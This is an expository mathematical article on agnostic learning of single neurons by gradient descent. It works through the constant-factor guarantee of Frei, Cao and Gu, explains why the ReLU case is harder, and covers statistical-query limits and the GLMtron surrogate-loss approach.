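# Agnostic learning of neural networks by gradient descent: guarantees when no network fits the labels

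## Learning when no network fits the labels

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples in a reasonable amount of time. Most theorems in the field assume that some rule from a known family produced the labels, perhaps with a little random noise. Agnostic learning theorems drop this assumption, so even the best rule in the family may have a large error. An algorithm succeeds if its error is close to the best rule's error, called OPT. For neural networks, the family is a set of networks, and the algorithm of most interest is gradient descent, which practitioners use, with variations, to train nearly all neural networks. How close gradient descent comes to OPT depends on the network, the inputs, and the amount of data and computing time.

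### Regression, neurons and gradient descent

In supervised regression an algorithm receives n examples, each a pair (x, y). The input x is a list of d numbers, in other words a point in d-dimensional space, and the label y is a single number. Theorists treat the examples as independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the algorithm never sees except through them. The output is a function h, and h is good if h(x) lies close to y on a fresh draw. With the squared loss, the average error on a fresh draw is the population risk,

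R(h) = E[(h(x) − y)²],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The same average over the n examples in hand is the empirical risk. An algorithm can compute only the empirical risk, while a guarantee worth having concerns the population risk.

A neuron is the function σ(w·x + b), where w is a vector of d weights, w·x is the sum of the products of weights and inputs, b is a number called the bias, and σ is a fixed function of one variable called the activation. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). A two-layer network of width m is a weighted sum of m neurons, a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ). A neuron depends on x only through its component along one direction, so it is a single-index model. A function that depends on x through a few directions is called a multi-index model.

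Gradient descent starts from some choice of weights, computes the direction in which the empirical risk falls fastest, moves the weights a small step that way, and repeats. For one neuron without a bias, each step is

w ← w − 2η · average of (σ(w·x) − y) σ′(w·x) x,

where η is the step size, σ′ is the slope of the activation, and the average runs over the n examples. The factor σ(w·x) − y is the current error on an example, and the slope scales it. For a ReLU the slope is zero whenever w·x is negative, so an example on that side has no influence on the step, however wrong the prediction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example or a small batch at each step in place of all n.

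Some papers put a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared loss to cancel the 2 in the update. *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) and *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) both do this. The convention matters only for comparing constants.

### Three assumptions about the labels

In the realisable setting, some network in the class fits every label exactly. For one neuron, this means y = σ(v·x) with unknown weights v. In the noisy teacher setting, a network still generates the labels but noise is added, so y = σ(v·x) + ξ, where ξ averages to zero at every input x but can vary in size with x. In the agnostic setting, y can be anything. The labels may follow a rule that no neuron resembles, or an adversary may have looked at the inputs and changed the labels where that does the most harm, which is why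 many papers use the term "adversarial label noise".

One line of algebra separates random noise from the adversarial kind. Write g for the best network in the class, with risk OPT, and h for any other function. Then

R(h) = E[(h(x) − g(x))²] + OPT + 2E[(h(x) − g(x))(g(x) − y)].

If the noise averages to zero at every input, the last term is zero for every h, so moving h closer to g always lowers the risk. Without that assumption, the last term can be positive or negative, and its size can reach 2·OPT^(1/2) times the root-mean-square distance between h and g. The gradient contains a corresponding term, so the labels can pull the weights away from v in a consistent direction, and this pull does not average out with more data.

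Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, named the agnostic setting and gave it its computational form. They chose the word for its root, "not known", because the designer of a learning algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation for the data. They started from the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A PAC algorithm may assume that a function from a known class produced the labels. For every distribution of inputs, it must find, with high probability, a function with error at most ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε and in the size of the problem.

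David Haussler had already weakened the assumption about the labels in 1992, but he studied how many examples learning takes, while Kearns and colleagues studied how much computation it takes. Besides the hypothesis class in Haussler's model, from which the algorithm picks its output, they introduced a "touchstone" class, or comparison class, whose best member sets the standard for that output.

### The forms a guarantee can take

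OPT is the smallest population risk that any function in the comparison class reaches. It depends on both the class and the distribution, and enlarging the class cannot raise it. Restrictions on the class also matter. Frei and colleagues, for instance, compare with neurons whose weight vector has length at most 1.

The additive guarantee, R(h) ≤ OPT + ε for any ε > 0, is the strongest of the usual forms. Kearns and colleagues use it in their definition of agnostic learning. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that achieving it is computationally intractable even for a single ReLU on Gaussian inputs. Most positive results instead prove a constant-factor guarantee, R(h) ≤ C·OPT + ε, where C depends on neither the dimension d nor ε. Papers write this as O(OPT) + ε. A sharper version, (1 + δ)·OPT + ε for any fixed δ > 0, is between the two in strength.

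Weaker results bound the risk by a power of OPT. For ReLU neurons the gradient descent theorem of Frei and colleagues gives O(OPT^(1/2)) + ε, and they describe an earlier algorithm by Goel and co-authors that reaches O(OPT^(2/3)) + ε on Gaussian inputs. Since OPT is usually below 1, taking a root makes it larger, and the loss gets worse as the fit gets better. With the hidden constants set to 1 and ε left out:

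| OPT | 2·OPT | OPT^(2/3) | OPT^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.01 |

When OPT is 0.0001, a square-root guarantee allows a hundred times the best possible risk. Guarantees that use a power of OPT also depend on the units of the labels. Doubling all labels and all network outputs multiplies every risk by 4 but OPT^(1/2) only by 2, so the constant in front must depend on some bound on the size of the data. Halving the loss does not change the constant C in a guarantee of C · OPT, but it changes the constant in a square-root guarantee by a factor of √2.

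A guarantee may also compare the trained network with a different class of networks, either smaller ones or ones with smoother activations. The bound is still OPT + ε or C·OPT + ε, but OPT is now the best risk in that other class. Results of this kind are the most common in the theory of wide networks.

Each of these bounds holds with high probability over the draw of the examples, and an efficient algorithm must achieve it using time and data polynomial in d and 1/ε. "Agnostic" refers only to the labels, so a theorem may still restrict the distribution of the inputs x, called the marginal. Common restrictions are that inputs have bounded length or are Gaussian.

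### An example with y = |x₁|

Suppose the d coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians and the label is y = |x₁|, with no noise. Under the squared loss (f(x) − y)², the zero function has risk E[x₁²] = 1.

A single ReLU without bias can achieve lower risk with weight 1 on x₁ and 0 elsewhere. When x₁ is positive, it outputs x₁, which matches the label. When x₁ is negative, it outputs 0, and the squared error is x₁². Since x₁ is negative half the time, the risk is 0.5. No other weights improve on this. A ReLU with unit direction u and scale c has risk 1 − 2cA + c²/2, where A is the average of |x₁|·σ(u·x). By symmetry, A equals half the average of |x₁|·|u·x|, which is at most 1/2. The risk is therefore at least 1 − c + c²/2, which has its minimum of 0.5 at c = 1.

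Two ReLUs fit the labels perfectly, because |x₁| = σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁). The same data are therefore realisable for networks of width two but agnostic for one neuron, where OPT = 0.5.

If E[y²] = 1 and the best single neuron has risk OPT = 1/2, a guarantee of 2·OPT + ε bounds the risk by 1 + ε, which the zero function achieves without looking at any data. In general the zero function has risk E[y²], the mean squared size of the labels, so a factor-C guarantee improves on it only when OPT is well below E[y²]/C. Proofs often produce large factors. The constant that Frei and colleagues obtain for strictly increasing activations is 12(L/γ)³ + 2, where L is the largest slope of the activation and γ the smallest slope in the relevant range. This constant is at least 14, so their bound improves on the zero function only if the best neuron's risk is less than about a fourteenth of E[y²].

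The example also changes if the class includes neurons with a bias. Zero weights and a bias of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 then give a constant function with risk 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, which is lower than the risk of any ReLU without a bias.

### Proper learning, improper learning and three sources of error

A proper learner outputs a member of the comparison class, as when gradient descent trains one ReLU and is compared with the best ReLU. An improper learner may output something else, such as a wide network when the comparison class contains only single neurons. Kearns and colleagues noted early that, for a fixed comparison class, allowing a richer set of outputs can remove obstacles that come only from the form of the answer. They gave the example of a family of logical formulas that algorithms can learn efficiently if they are allowed to output a more expressive kind of formula. An improper learner can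 even achieve risk below OPT. On the |x₁| data, a network of width two can reach risk 0, while the best single neuron has risk 0.5.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split the error of a learned function into three parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best function of any kind and the best function in the class. Estimation error, or sampling error, arises because the algorithm minimises the empirical risk instead of the population risk. Optimisation error is the gap between the minimiser of the empirical risk and the function the algorithm returns.

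In agnostic theory, OPT includes both approximation error and any label noise. For one neuron, OPT is entirely approximation error on the |x₁| data and entirely noise with a noisy teacher. A proper learner's excess over OPT consists of sampling and optimisation error. Sampling error shrinks as n grows, and for functions that are linear in their d parameters, Bottou and Bousquet give a basic bound proportional to √(d/n). In a guarantee of the form C·OPT + ε, the extra (C − 1)·OPT leaves room for optimisation error, which more data does not remove.

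### Why computing time is the obstacle

With unlimited computing time, one could lay a fine grid over all weight vectors of bounded length, compute the empirical risk at every grid point and keep the best. Kearns and colleagues give the argument for why this works with arbitrary labels. With enough examples, every hypothesis has an empirical risk within ε/3 of its population risk. The grid contains a hypothesis whose population risk is at most OPT + ε/3, so its empirical risk is at most OPT + 2ε/3. The selected hypothesis has an empirical risk no higher than that, so its population risk is at most OPT + ε. For neurons with bounded weights, inputs and labels, a polynomial number of examples suffices.

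The grid is what makes the method useless. With only ten values per weight and d = 100 it has 10¹⁰⁰ points.

If σ is the identity, the empirical risk is a convex function of the weights, and standard regression finds its minimum quickly. If σ is a ReLU or a sigmoid, the risk is not convex, and Frei and colleagues cite findings from the 1980s and 1990s that it can have many spurious local minima even for a single neuron. Those findings led some researchers to run gradient descent on a convex surrogate for the squared loss.

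In 1994, Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can find a logical conjunction (an "and" of variables) almost as accurate as the best conjunction, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers expect. The result holds even when a short formula generates the labels and the algorithm knows that formula. In that case nothing about the labels remains to be learned, so the whole difficulty is the computation needed to find the best simple approximation.

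Sample size still matters within the polynomial range. A ReLU with a high threshold outputs zero on most Gaussian inputs, so most labels carry little information about its weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a learner that chooses which inputs to label from a random pool needs about d/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors, unless the pool is larger than any polynomial.

### Statistical queries

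To show that every polynomial-time algorithm fails at some task, theorists need an unproven assumption from complexity theory. They can avoid the assumption if they restrict how the algorithm accesses the data. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced the most influential restriction. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm submits a bounded function q(x, y) and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the average E[q(x, y)]. It never receives individual examples. An empirical average over on the order of 1/τ² examples can answer such a query, so a smaller tolerance corresponds to a larger sample.

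The restriction makes some easily solved problems hard. If each label is the product of a hidden subset of ±1 inputs (a parity), an algorithm with noise-free examples can find the subset by solving linear equations, but Kearns proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can find it.

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm has narrower access still. It may ask about the label only through averages of the form E[y·φ(x)], with φ a bounded function of the input. Bshouty and Feldman defined this model in 2002, according to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). Gradient descent on the squared loss fits it closely. For one neuron, the gradient of the population risk is

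∇R(w) = 2E[σ(w·x)σ′(w·x)x] − 2E[y·σ′(w·x)x].

The average on the left depends only on the input distribution and the current weights. The one on the right is the average of the label times a function of x. Its coordinate j is a correlational query with φ(x) = σ′(w·x)xⱼ, after rescaling to keep φ bounded. The same calculation works for any differentiable network, with the derivative of the output with respect to each weight in place of σ′(w·x)xⱼ.

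Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, extends this to whole training runs. Suppose we know the input distribution and train a network with p parameters by T steps of gradient descent on the population risk, adding Gaussian noise of size s at each step. A CSQ algorithm with tolerance of order δs/(T√p) can then reproduce the run, except with probability δ. Lower bounds for CSQ algorithms therefore also apply to this form of gradient descent.

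SGD on individual examples can get past the limit. After one step on an example, the weights contain a multiple of y·x. If the next step uses the same example, the slope σ′(w·x) depends on y, so the update depends on y in a nonlinear way that no correlational query can capture. A calculation in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows this effect at the second gradient step, with an unmodified squared loss and a suitably large step size.

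## The convergence proof for one neuron on bounded data

Frei and colleagues proved their constant-factor guarantee for gradient descent on one neuron with a strictly increasing activation and bounded data. The proof is short, and one of its inequalities accounts for most of the factor in front of OPT.

### The theorem

The learner is proper. It trains a single neuron σ(w·x) without a bias, and its risk is compared with that of the best neuron whose weight vector v has length at most 1. The population risk is F(w) = ½E[(σ(w·x) − y)²], the empirical risk F̂(w) is the same average over the n examples, and OPT = F(v). Every input has length at most B and every label has absolute value at most B_Y. The theorem assumes nothing about how x and y are related.

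The activation σ must be non-decreasing, with a slope of at most L everywhere and at least some γ > 0 on the interval from −2B to 2B. The leaky ReLU (z for positive z and c·z for negative z, with a small positive c), the sigmoid and tanh all qualify. The ReLU does not, because its slope is 0 on the negative side. Requiring σ to be non-decreasing also excludes periodic activations. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, point out that for a periodic activation and Gaussian inputs the gradient barely depends on the target weights, so a tiny amount of noise is enough to keep any gradient method from finding the target.

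Gradient descent starts at w = 0, uses all n examples at every step, and keeps a fixed step size η of at most γ/(8L³B²). With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the weight vectors it visits satisfies

F(w_t) ≤ C₁·OPT + C₂/√n, with C₁ = 12(L/γ)³ + 2.

C₂ depends on L, γ, B, B_Y and log(1/δ), but not directly on the dimension d. Reaching a final error of O(OPT) + ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² examples and 1/ε steps.

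For the ReLU, the theorem requires an extra condition on how the inputs are spread out, and its bound is O(OPT^(1/2)) + ε. The number of examples rises to about 1/ε⁴ and the number of steps to about 1/ε².

### Each step moves the weights closer to v

The proof uses two auxiliary errors, which compare w with the best neuron instead of with the labels:

G(w) = ½E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²]

H(w) = ½E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))² σ′(w·x)].

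G is the mean squared gap between the two neurons. H is the same mean with each squared gap weighted by the slope of the trained neuron, and it arises because the gradient contains that slope. Ĝ and Ĥ are the corresponding averages over the sample.

The analysis tracks the squared distance ‖w_t − v‖², which the algorithm itself cannot compute. One step changes it by

‖w_t − v‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − v‖² = 2η ∇F̂(w_t)·(w_t − v) − η²‖∇F̂(w_t)‖².

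The step reduces the distance if the inner product on the right is large enough. Adding and subtracting σ(v·x) inside the error splits that inner product into a progress term P and a cross term N:

P = average of (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ′(w·x) (w·x − v·x)

N = average of (σ(v·x) − y) σ′(w·x) (w·x − v·x).

P is the pull towards v that would remain if v fitted every label. It is never negative, because σ is non-decreasing, so the two differences have the same sign. N contains the errors of v on the labels, and in the agnostic setting it can have either sign.

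Since the slope is at least γ, P is at least γ times the average of σ′(w·x)(w·x − v·x)². For N, the proof uses Young's inequality, ab ≤ a²/(2γ) + γb²/2. This bounds the damage from N by two pieces. One is half of the lower bound on P, so half of the progress survives. The other is at most (L/γ)·F̂(v). Because σ cannot change faster than L times its input, the surviving half of P is at least (γ/L²)·Ĥ(w). Together these give the central inequality of the proof:

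∇F̂(w)·(w − v) ≥ (γ/L²)·Ĥ(w) − (L/γ)·F̂(v).

The squared length of the gradient is at most 4LB²·Ĥ(w) + 4L²B²·F̂(v), and the limit on η keeps its contribution small. The decrease in squared distance is then at least

η[(γ/L²)·Ĥ(w_t) − 5(L/γ)·F̂(v)].

While Ĥ(w_t) is above 6(L³/γ²)·F̂(v), the bracket is above (L/γ)·F̂(v), so each step reduces the squared distance by at least η(L/γ)·F̂(v). (The published proof prints ηγL·F̂(v) here, but its own inequalities give L/γ. The slip affects only the number of steps.)

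The squared distance starts at no more than 1, because w starts at 0 and v has length at most 1. It cannot fall below 0, so such a reduction can happen at most γ/(ηL·F̂(v)) times. With the largest allowed step size, this limit is 8L²B²/F̂(v), or 800 steps if L = B = 1 and the best neuron has empirical risk 0.01. Within that many steps, the weights must reach a point where Ĥ is at most 6(L³/γ²)·F̂(v).

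The proof also needs the slope to stay at least γ until gradient descent reaches the good point. Up to then, the distance from w_t to v only shrinks, so w_t stays within 1 of v and has length at most 2. Then |w_t·x| is at most 2B, which is inside the interval where the slope is at least γ. The same reasoning allows other starting points. Frei and colleagues note that for strictly increasing activations, any start within a constant distance of v works, including random Gaussian weights with variance of order 1/d.

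### From the sample to the population

The slope in Ĥ is at least γ, so Ĝ ≤ Ĥ/γ. At the good iterate, Ĝ is at most 6(L/γ)³·F̂(v). Two statistical facts extend this bound to fresh data.

Because the neuron v does not depend on the sample, its empirical risk F̂(v) is an average of n independent bounded numbers, so with high probability it differs from OPT by at most a multiple of 1/√n.

The good iterate depends on the sample, so G and Ĝ must be close at every weight vector it could equal. Frei and colleagues bound the gap for all w within distance 1 of v at once, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For linear functions with bounded weights and inputs, this complexity shrinks like 1/√n regardless of dimension.

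Finally, the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives F(w) ≤ 2G(w) + 2·OPT for any labels. Substituting G(w) ≤ 6(L/γ)³·OPT + O(1/√n) gives F(w) ≤ (12(L/γ)³ + 2)·OPT + O(1/√n).

The theorem's guarantee holds for some iterate, not necessarily the last. Once Ĥ falls below the threshold, the inequality no longer guarantees that the next step reduces the distance, and the proof does not rule out the weights moving away again. The learner cannot compute H to find the good iterate, because H depends on the unknown v, so it has to store the iterates and choose among them. The standard method is to estimate the risk of each on held-out examples and keep the one with the lowest estimate, which requires about log(T)/ε² more examples for T stored iterates. OPT is also unknown, but the learner can set T from n alone, since a longer run still contains the good iterate.

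### What the constant is worth

The factor C₁ depends on the activation through L/γ and, for activations that flatten out, on the input bound B through γ.

| Activation | Input bound B | L | γ | C₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | any | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Leaky ReLU, lower slope 0.5 | any | 1 | 0.5 | 98 |
| Leaky ReLU, lower slope 0.1 | any | 1 | 0.1 | 12,002 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0.25 | 0.105 | about 164 |
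| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0177 | about 34,000 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 0.25 | 0.000045 | about 2 × 10¹² |

For the leaky ReLU with slope 0.5, a bound of 98 times the best neuron's error improves on always predicting zero only if the best neuron accounts for about 99% of the mean squared label. With slope 0.1, it must account for more than 99.99%. The sigmoid starts from a better baseline because it outputs 1/2 for every input at w = 0, so for labels between 0 and 1 its mean squared error is at most 0.25 before training. A factor of 164 guarantees an improvement on 0.25 only if the best sigmoid's mean squared error is below about 0.0015, a typical error of about 0.04.

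The required sample size has similar constants. For the leaky ReLU with slope 0.5, inputs and labels bounded by 1, and 95% confidence, the final bound multiplies the error in estimating OPT by 96, and reducing that term alone to 0.01 takes about 58 billion examples. These figures are impractical for planning a training run, but the theorem establishes that the risk is at most proportional to OPT, with a factor that stays fixed as OPT shrinks and as the number of examples grows.

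Part of the factor C₁ comes from loose bounds in the proof. Tracking constants more carefully in the central argument lowers the 6 to 2, which reduces C₁ to 4(L/γ)³ + 2. The gap is larger for the identity activation, where gradient descent reaches OPT + ε because the loss is convex, but the original formula gives C₁ = 14. In that case the cross term equals ∇F̂(v)·(w − v), which is close to zero for large n if v is a minimum inside the unit ball, but the proof bounds it by its worst possible value.

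However, the factor for the sigmoid must grow somewhat with B. *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that, with arbitrary inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant factor for sigmoids or ReLUs, even one that may output something other than a neuron. This is consistent with the theorem, because C₁ is constant only for a fixed B, and it leaves open whether the factor must grow exponentially.

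The input bound B can also grow with the dimension. If each of the d coordinates is +1 or −1, every input has length √d, so the sigmoid rows for B = 2 and B = 5 correspond to only 4 and 25 coordinates. Frei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the result for inputs whose length does not grow with d. Dividing the inputs by √d brings B back to 1, but it weakens the comparison class, because a weight vector of length 1 on the rescaled inputs corresponds to one of length 1/√d on the originals. For most directions v·x is then close to 0, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and OPT may be much larger. The leaky ReLU avoids this problem in C₁ because its slope is at least c everywhere, though B still affects the number of steps and examples.

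### Why the ReLU is harder

Two ReLU neurons with weights v and w can produce nearly the same output even when v·x and w·x are far apart. Suppose that on some example v·x = −1 and w·x = 0.01, and that the label is 0.1 above the output of the best neuron. The contribution to the cross term N is −0.1 × 1.01, or about −0.1. With a leaky ReLU of slope 0.5, the outputs are −0.5 and 0.01, and the contribution to the progress term P is 0.51 × 1.01, or about 0.52, which is more than enough to offset N. With a ReLU, the outputs are 0 and 0.01, and the contribution to P is only about 0.01, which is too small to offset N.

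Young's inequality therefore no longer works, because there is too little of P to absorb its second piece. Frei and colleagues bound N by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead. N is at worst −‖w − v‖ times the length of the average of (σ(v·x) − y)σ′(w·x)x. As long as w is within 1 of v, this is no worse than −B·(2F̂(v))^(1/2). The central inequality becomes, up to constants,

∇F̂(w)·(w − v) ≥ 2Ĥ(w) − B·F̂(v)^(1/2).

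Steps are guaranteed to make progress only while Ĥ is above the order of B·F̂(v)^(1/2), which is why the final bound contains a square root. The paper left open whether the square root was an artefact of the analysis or a consequence of the non-convex loss. For well-spread inputs it was an artefact, since *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) later reached O(OPT) + ε with gradient descent on the squared loss. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) obtained a constant factor on Gaussian inputs for a broad class of monotone activations, using updates that are not gradient steps.

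The flat side of the ReLU also invalidates the step from H to G. Inputs with w·x < 0 contribute nothing to H, so the trained neuron could be badly wrong on those inputs while H is zero. Yehudai and Shamir built a distribution on which this happens and gradient descent stalls, even though OPT = 0.

The construction uses d equally likely points, one on each coordinate axis. Point i is either e_i or −e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The target v has length 1 and gives every point the label 1/√d. Random initialisation draws each weight independently, and the construction picks the sign of each point so that the initial neuron is active on it with probability at most 1/2. Under the convention σ′(0) = 0, an inactive point contributes nothing to the gradient. No other point affects weight i, so if point i starts inactive, that weight never moves and the neuron always outputs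 0 on point i.

With probability exponentially close to 1, at least a quarter of the points are inactive at the start. Each of them adds 1/(2d²) to the halved risk, so the risk never falls below 1/(8d), a quarter of the zero function's risk of 1/(2d). Some neuron fits the data perfectly, so OPT = 0 and no bound of the form C·OPT or C·OPT^(1/2) can hold for descent on this problem. The same argument covers gradient descent, SGD and gradient flow (the limit of very small steps).

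The failure depends on the random start. If gradient descent starts from w = 0 with the convention σ′(0) = 1, which Frei and colleagues adopt, the first step activates every point, and descent then finds v. With σ′(0) = 0, the gradient at the origin is zero and the weights never move.

In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found a similar failure on inputs that include both e_i and −e_i. Their labels come from a noiseless ReLU whose weights have random signs. Averaged over those signs, the risk after one pass of SGD with σ′(0) = 0 is at least half that of the zero function, for any starting point and any initial step size below 1.

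Yehudai and Shamir traced the problem to inputs concentrated in a few separate places and introduced an assumption that excludes such inputs. It requires that the projection of the input distribution onto any plane through the origin have density at least β at every point within distance α of the origin. Gaussian inputs satisfy this with α and β independent of d, but a distribution on d points violates it because its projections have no density.

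The assumption repairs the step from H to G. Since w_t stays within 1 of v, the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, so the inputs on which both neurons are active fill at least a quarter of the plane containing w_t and v. The density bound puts enough probability in that region, spread over enough directions, that the two neurons can agree there only if w_t is close to v. Yehudai and Shamir proved that, when the labels are exact, gradient descent converges to v under this assumption with probability close to 1/2 from a small random start, and with probability near 1 for gradient flow on spherically symmetric inputs.

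In the agnostic theorem, the ReLU constant is of order B/ν, where ν = α⁴β/(8√2). The dimension d does not appear explicitly, but it enters through these parameters for every input distribution the theorem covers. The density condition makes the mean of (u·x)² at least πα⁴β/4 in every direction u, so the mean squared length of x is at least d times that amount. If α and β are constants, B therefore grows at least as fast as √d. If the inputs stay in the unit ball, α⁴β must shrink at least as fast as 1/d, so 1/ν grows at least as fast as d.

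### Where random noise makes the factor disappear

Frei and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches OPT + ε in the noisy teacher setting. As before, strictly increasing activations need only bounded inputs, while the ReLU also needs the spread assumption. In both cases, gradient descent needs about 1/ε² examples and steps, up to logarithmic factors.

The difference lies in the cross term. With ξ for the noise, it now equals

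N = −(average of ξ·σ′(w·x)·x)·(w − v).

The average in brackets is a vector of random errors with mean zero, so for fixed slopes its length shrinks like 1/√n, with an extra factor √(log d) if the noise is unbounded. The central inequality for the two settings is, up to constants that depend on L and γ:

| Labels | Lower bound on ∇F̂(w)·(w − v) | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, strictly increasing σ | Ĥ(w) − F̂(v) | the loss term tends to OPT |
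| Arbitrary, ReLU | Ĥ(w) − B·F̂(v)^(1/2) | the loss term tends to B·OPT^(1/2) |
| Noisy teacher, either activation | Ĥ(w) − K, with K of order 1/√n | the loss term tends to 0 |

The factor on OPT in the agnostic guarantee comes mainly from the bound on N, where the proof must subtract a multiple of F̂(v) however large n is. A smaller part comes from the last step, which uses F ≤ 2G + 2·OPT because the labels are arbitrary. For a noisy teacher, F = G + OPT exactly.

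The published proof for the noisy teacher has a gap. The lemma that bounds the average noise vector treats the slopes σ′(w·x) as fixed numbers, but after the first step they depend on the sample through w. Drawing fresh examples for each step would fix this but require more data.

An older algorithm avoids the difficulty. Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, introduced GLMtron, which makes the same update as gradient descent but leaves out the slope:

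w ← w + average of (y − σ(w·x))x.

The noise now enters through the average of ξ·x, which is the same vector at every step, so one concentration bound covers the whole run. For a known non-decreasing activation with slope at most 1, inputs in the unit ball and labels between 0 and 1, Kakade and colleagues proved that some iterate has risk at most OPT plus a term of order W·√(log(n)/n), where W bounds the length of the target weights. They suggested using held-out data to find this iterate. The distance argument used by Frei and colleagues comes from this proof.

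GLMtron needs no spread assumption, because an inactive example still moves the weights when the neuron's output differs from the label. Wu and colleagues proved that GLMtron brings the risk as close to zero as desired on the noiseless data where SGD kept half the risk of the zero function. They also showed that, with noisy labels on the same kind of inputs, GLMtron's excess risk is at most a constant factor times SGD's when each uses its best step size and the starting weights are not too far from the target relative to the noise.

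## Constant-factor proofs for the ReLU on well-spread inputs

On Gaussian inputs, the best polynomial-time guarantee for a single ReLU improved from O(OPT^(2/3)) + ε in 2019 to O(OPT) + ε in 2020. The improvement came from using GLMtron's update, which is gradient descent without the slope factor. A constant factor is the natural target because OPT + ε does not appear to be achievable in polynomial time.

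Many of the results also cover log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies are log-concave. A distribution is isotropic if its mean is zero and the average of (u·x)² is 1 for every unit vector u. As before, v is the weight vector of the best neuron. The risk R(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y)²] has no factor of 1/2 here, and neurons have no bias unless stated otherwise.

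### Where the exponent 2/3 came from

In *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019), Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans turned ReLU regression into a classification problem. They assumed standard Gaussian inputs, labels between 0 and 1, and a best weight vector v of length 1. Their algorithm picks a threshold α and replaces each label y with +1 if y is above α and −1 otherwise. It then runs a known algorithm for learning halfspaces (rules that classify x by the sign of w·x) and returns the resulting unit vector w.

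The analysis counts the examples on which the new label differs from the sign of v·x. This happens for one of two reasons:

- The original label was at least α away from σ(v·x). Since the mean squared distance is OPT, at most a fraction OPT/α² of examples can be this far off.
- The value v·x lies between 0 and 2α, where a small error can push the label across the threshold. For a Gaussian this has probability below 2α.

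When a fraction p of the labels are wrong, the halfspace algorithm returns a w within O(p) of v, so ‖w − v‖ is at most of order OPT/α² + 2α. The risk is at most 2·OPT + 2‖w − v‖². Setting α = OPT^(1/3) balances the two terms in the bound on ‖w − v‖ and makes ‖w − v‖² at most of order OPT^(2/3).

If OPT is 0.0001, the best ReLU has a typical error of 0.01. The threshold is about 0.046, and by the count, up to 14% of the new labels could be wrong. Thresholding loses most of the information in the labels, because labels of 0.1 and 0.9 both become +1. Goel and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach O(OPT) + ε.

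For standard Gaussian inputs, whose length is about √d, the square-root bound of Frei and colleagues becomes O(√(d·OPT)), as Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022) point out in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent*. With OPT = 0.0001 and d = 10,000, d·OPT is 1, so the bound is worse than the risk of always predicting zero, which is about 0.5 when v has length 1.

### A convex loss without the slope

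The gradient of the squared loss, halved, is E[(σ(w·x) − y)σ′(w·x)x]. GLMtron drops the factor σ′(w·x) and moves along

g(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y)x].

This vector is the gradient of a different loss. For a single example, define

ℓ(w) = ∫₀^(w·x) (σ(r) − y) dr.

By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓ is (σ(w·x) − y)x, the integrand at the upper limit times x. The Hessian is σ′(w·x)xxᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues if σ is non-decreasing. The loss is therefore convex, and gradient descent can minimise it without getting stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

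For the identity activation, ℓ is half the squared loss minus a constant. For the sigmoid, it is the logistic loss up to a constant, and for the ReLU, it is ½σ(w·x)² − y(w·x). Auer, Herbster and Warmuth defined the surrogate ℓ in the 1990s.

Because the surrogate keeps inactive examples in the update, labels that no ReLU can fit can still change the weights. If w·x = −1 and the label is −0.5, the update pushes w·x further below zero, although the output, 0, is already as close to the label as a ReLU can get. The surrogate's minimizer can therefore differ from the best ReLU.

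### From a small surrogate gradient to O(OPT)

For Gaussian inputs, one can find the surrogate's minimum by hand. Write the ReLU as σ(z) = (z + |z|)/2. Since x and −x are equally likely, E[|w·x|x] = 0, and therefore E[σ(w·x)x] = E[(w·x)x]/2 = w/2. The gradient is

g(w) = w/2 − E[yx],

which is zero at w̄ = 2E[yx]. Applying the same identity to v gives

w̄ − v = 2E[(y − σ(v·x))x].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the component of the average on the right along any unit vector by OPT^(1/2). The surrogate's minimiser w̄ is therefore within 2·OPT^(1/2) of v, even if an adversary chose the labels. A ReLU's output changes no faster than its input, so R(w̄) ≤ 2·OPT + 2‖w̄ − v‖² ≤ 10·OPT.

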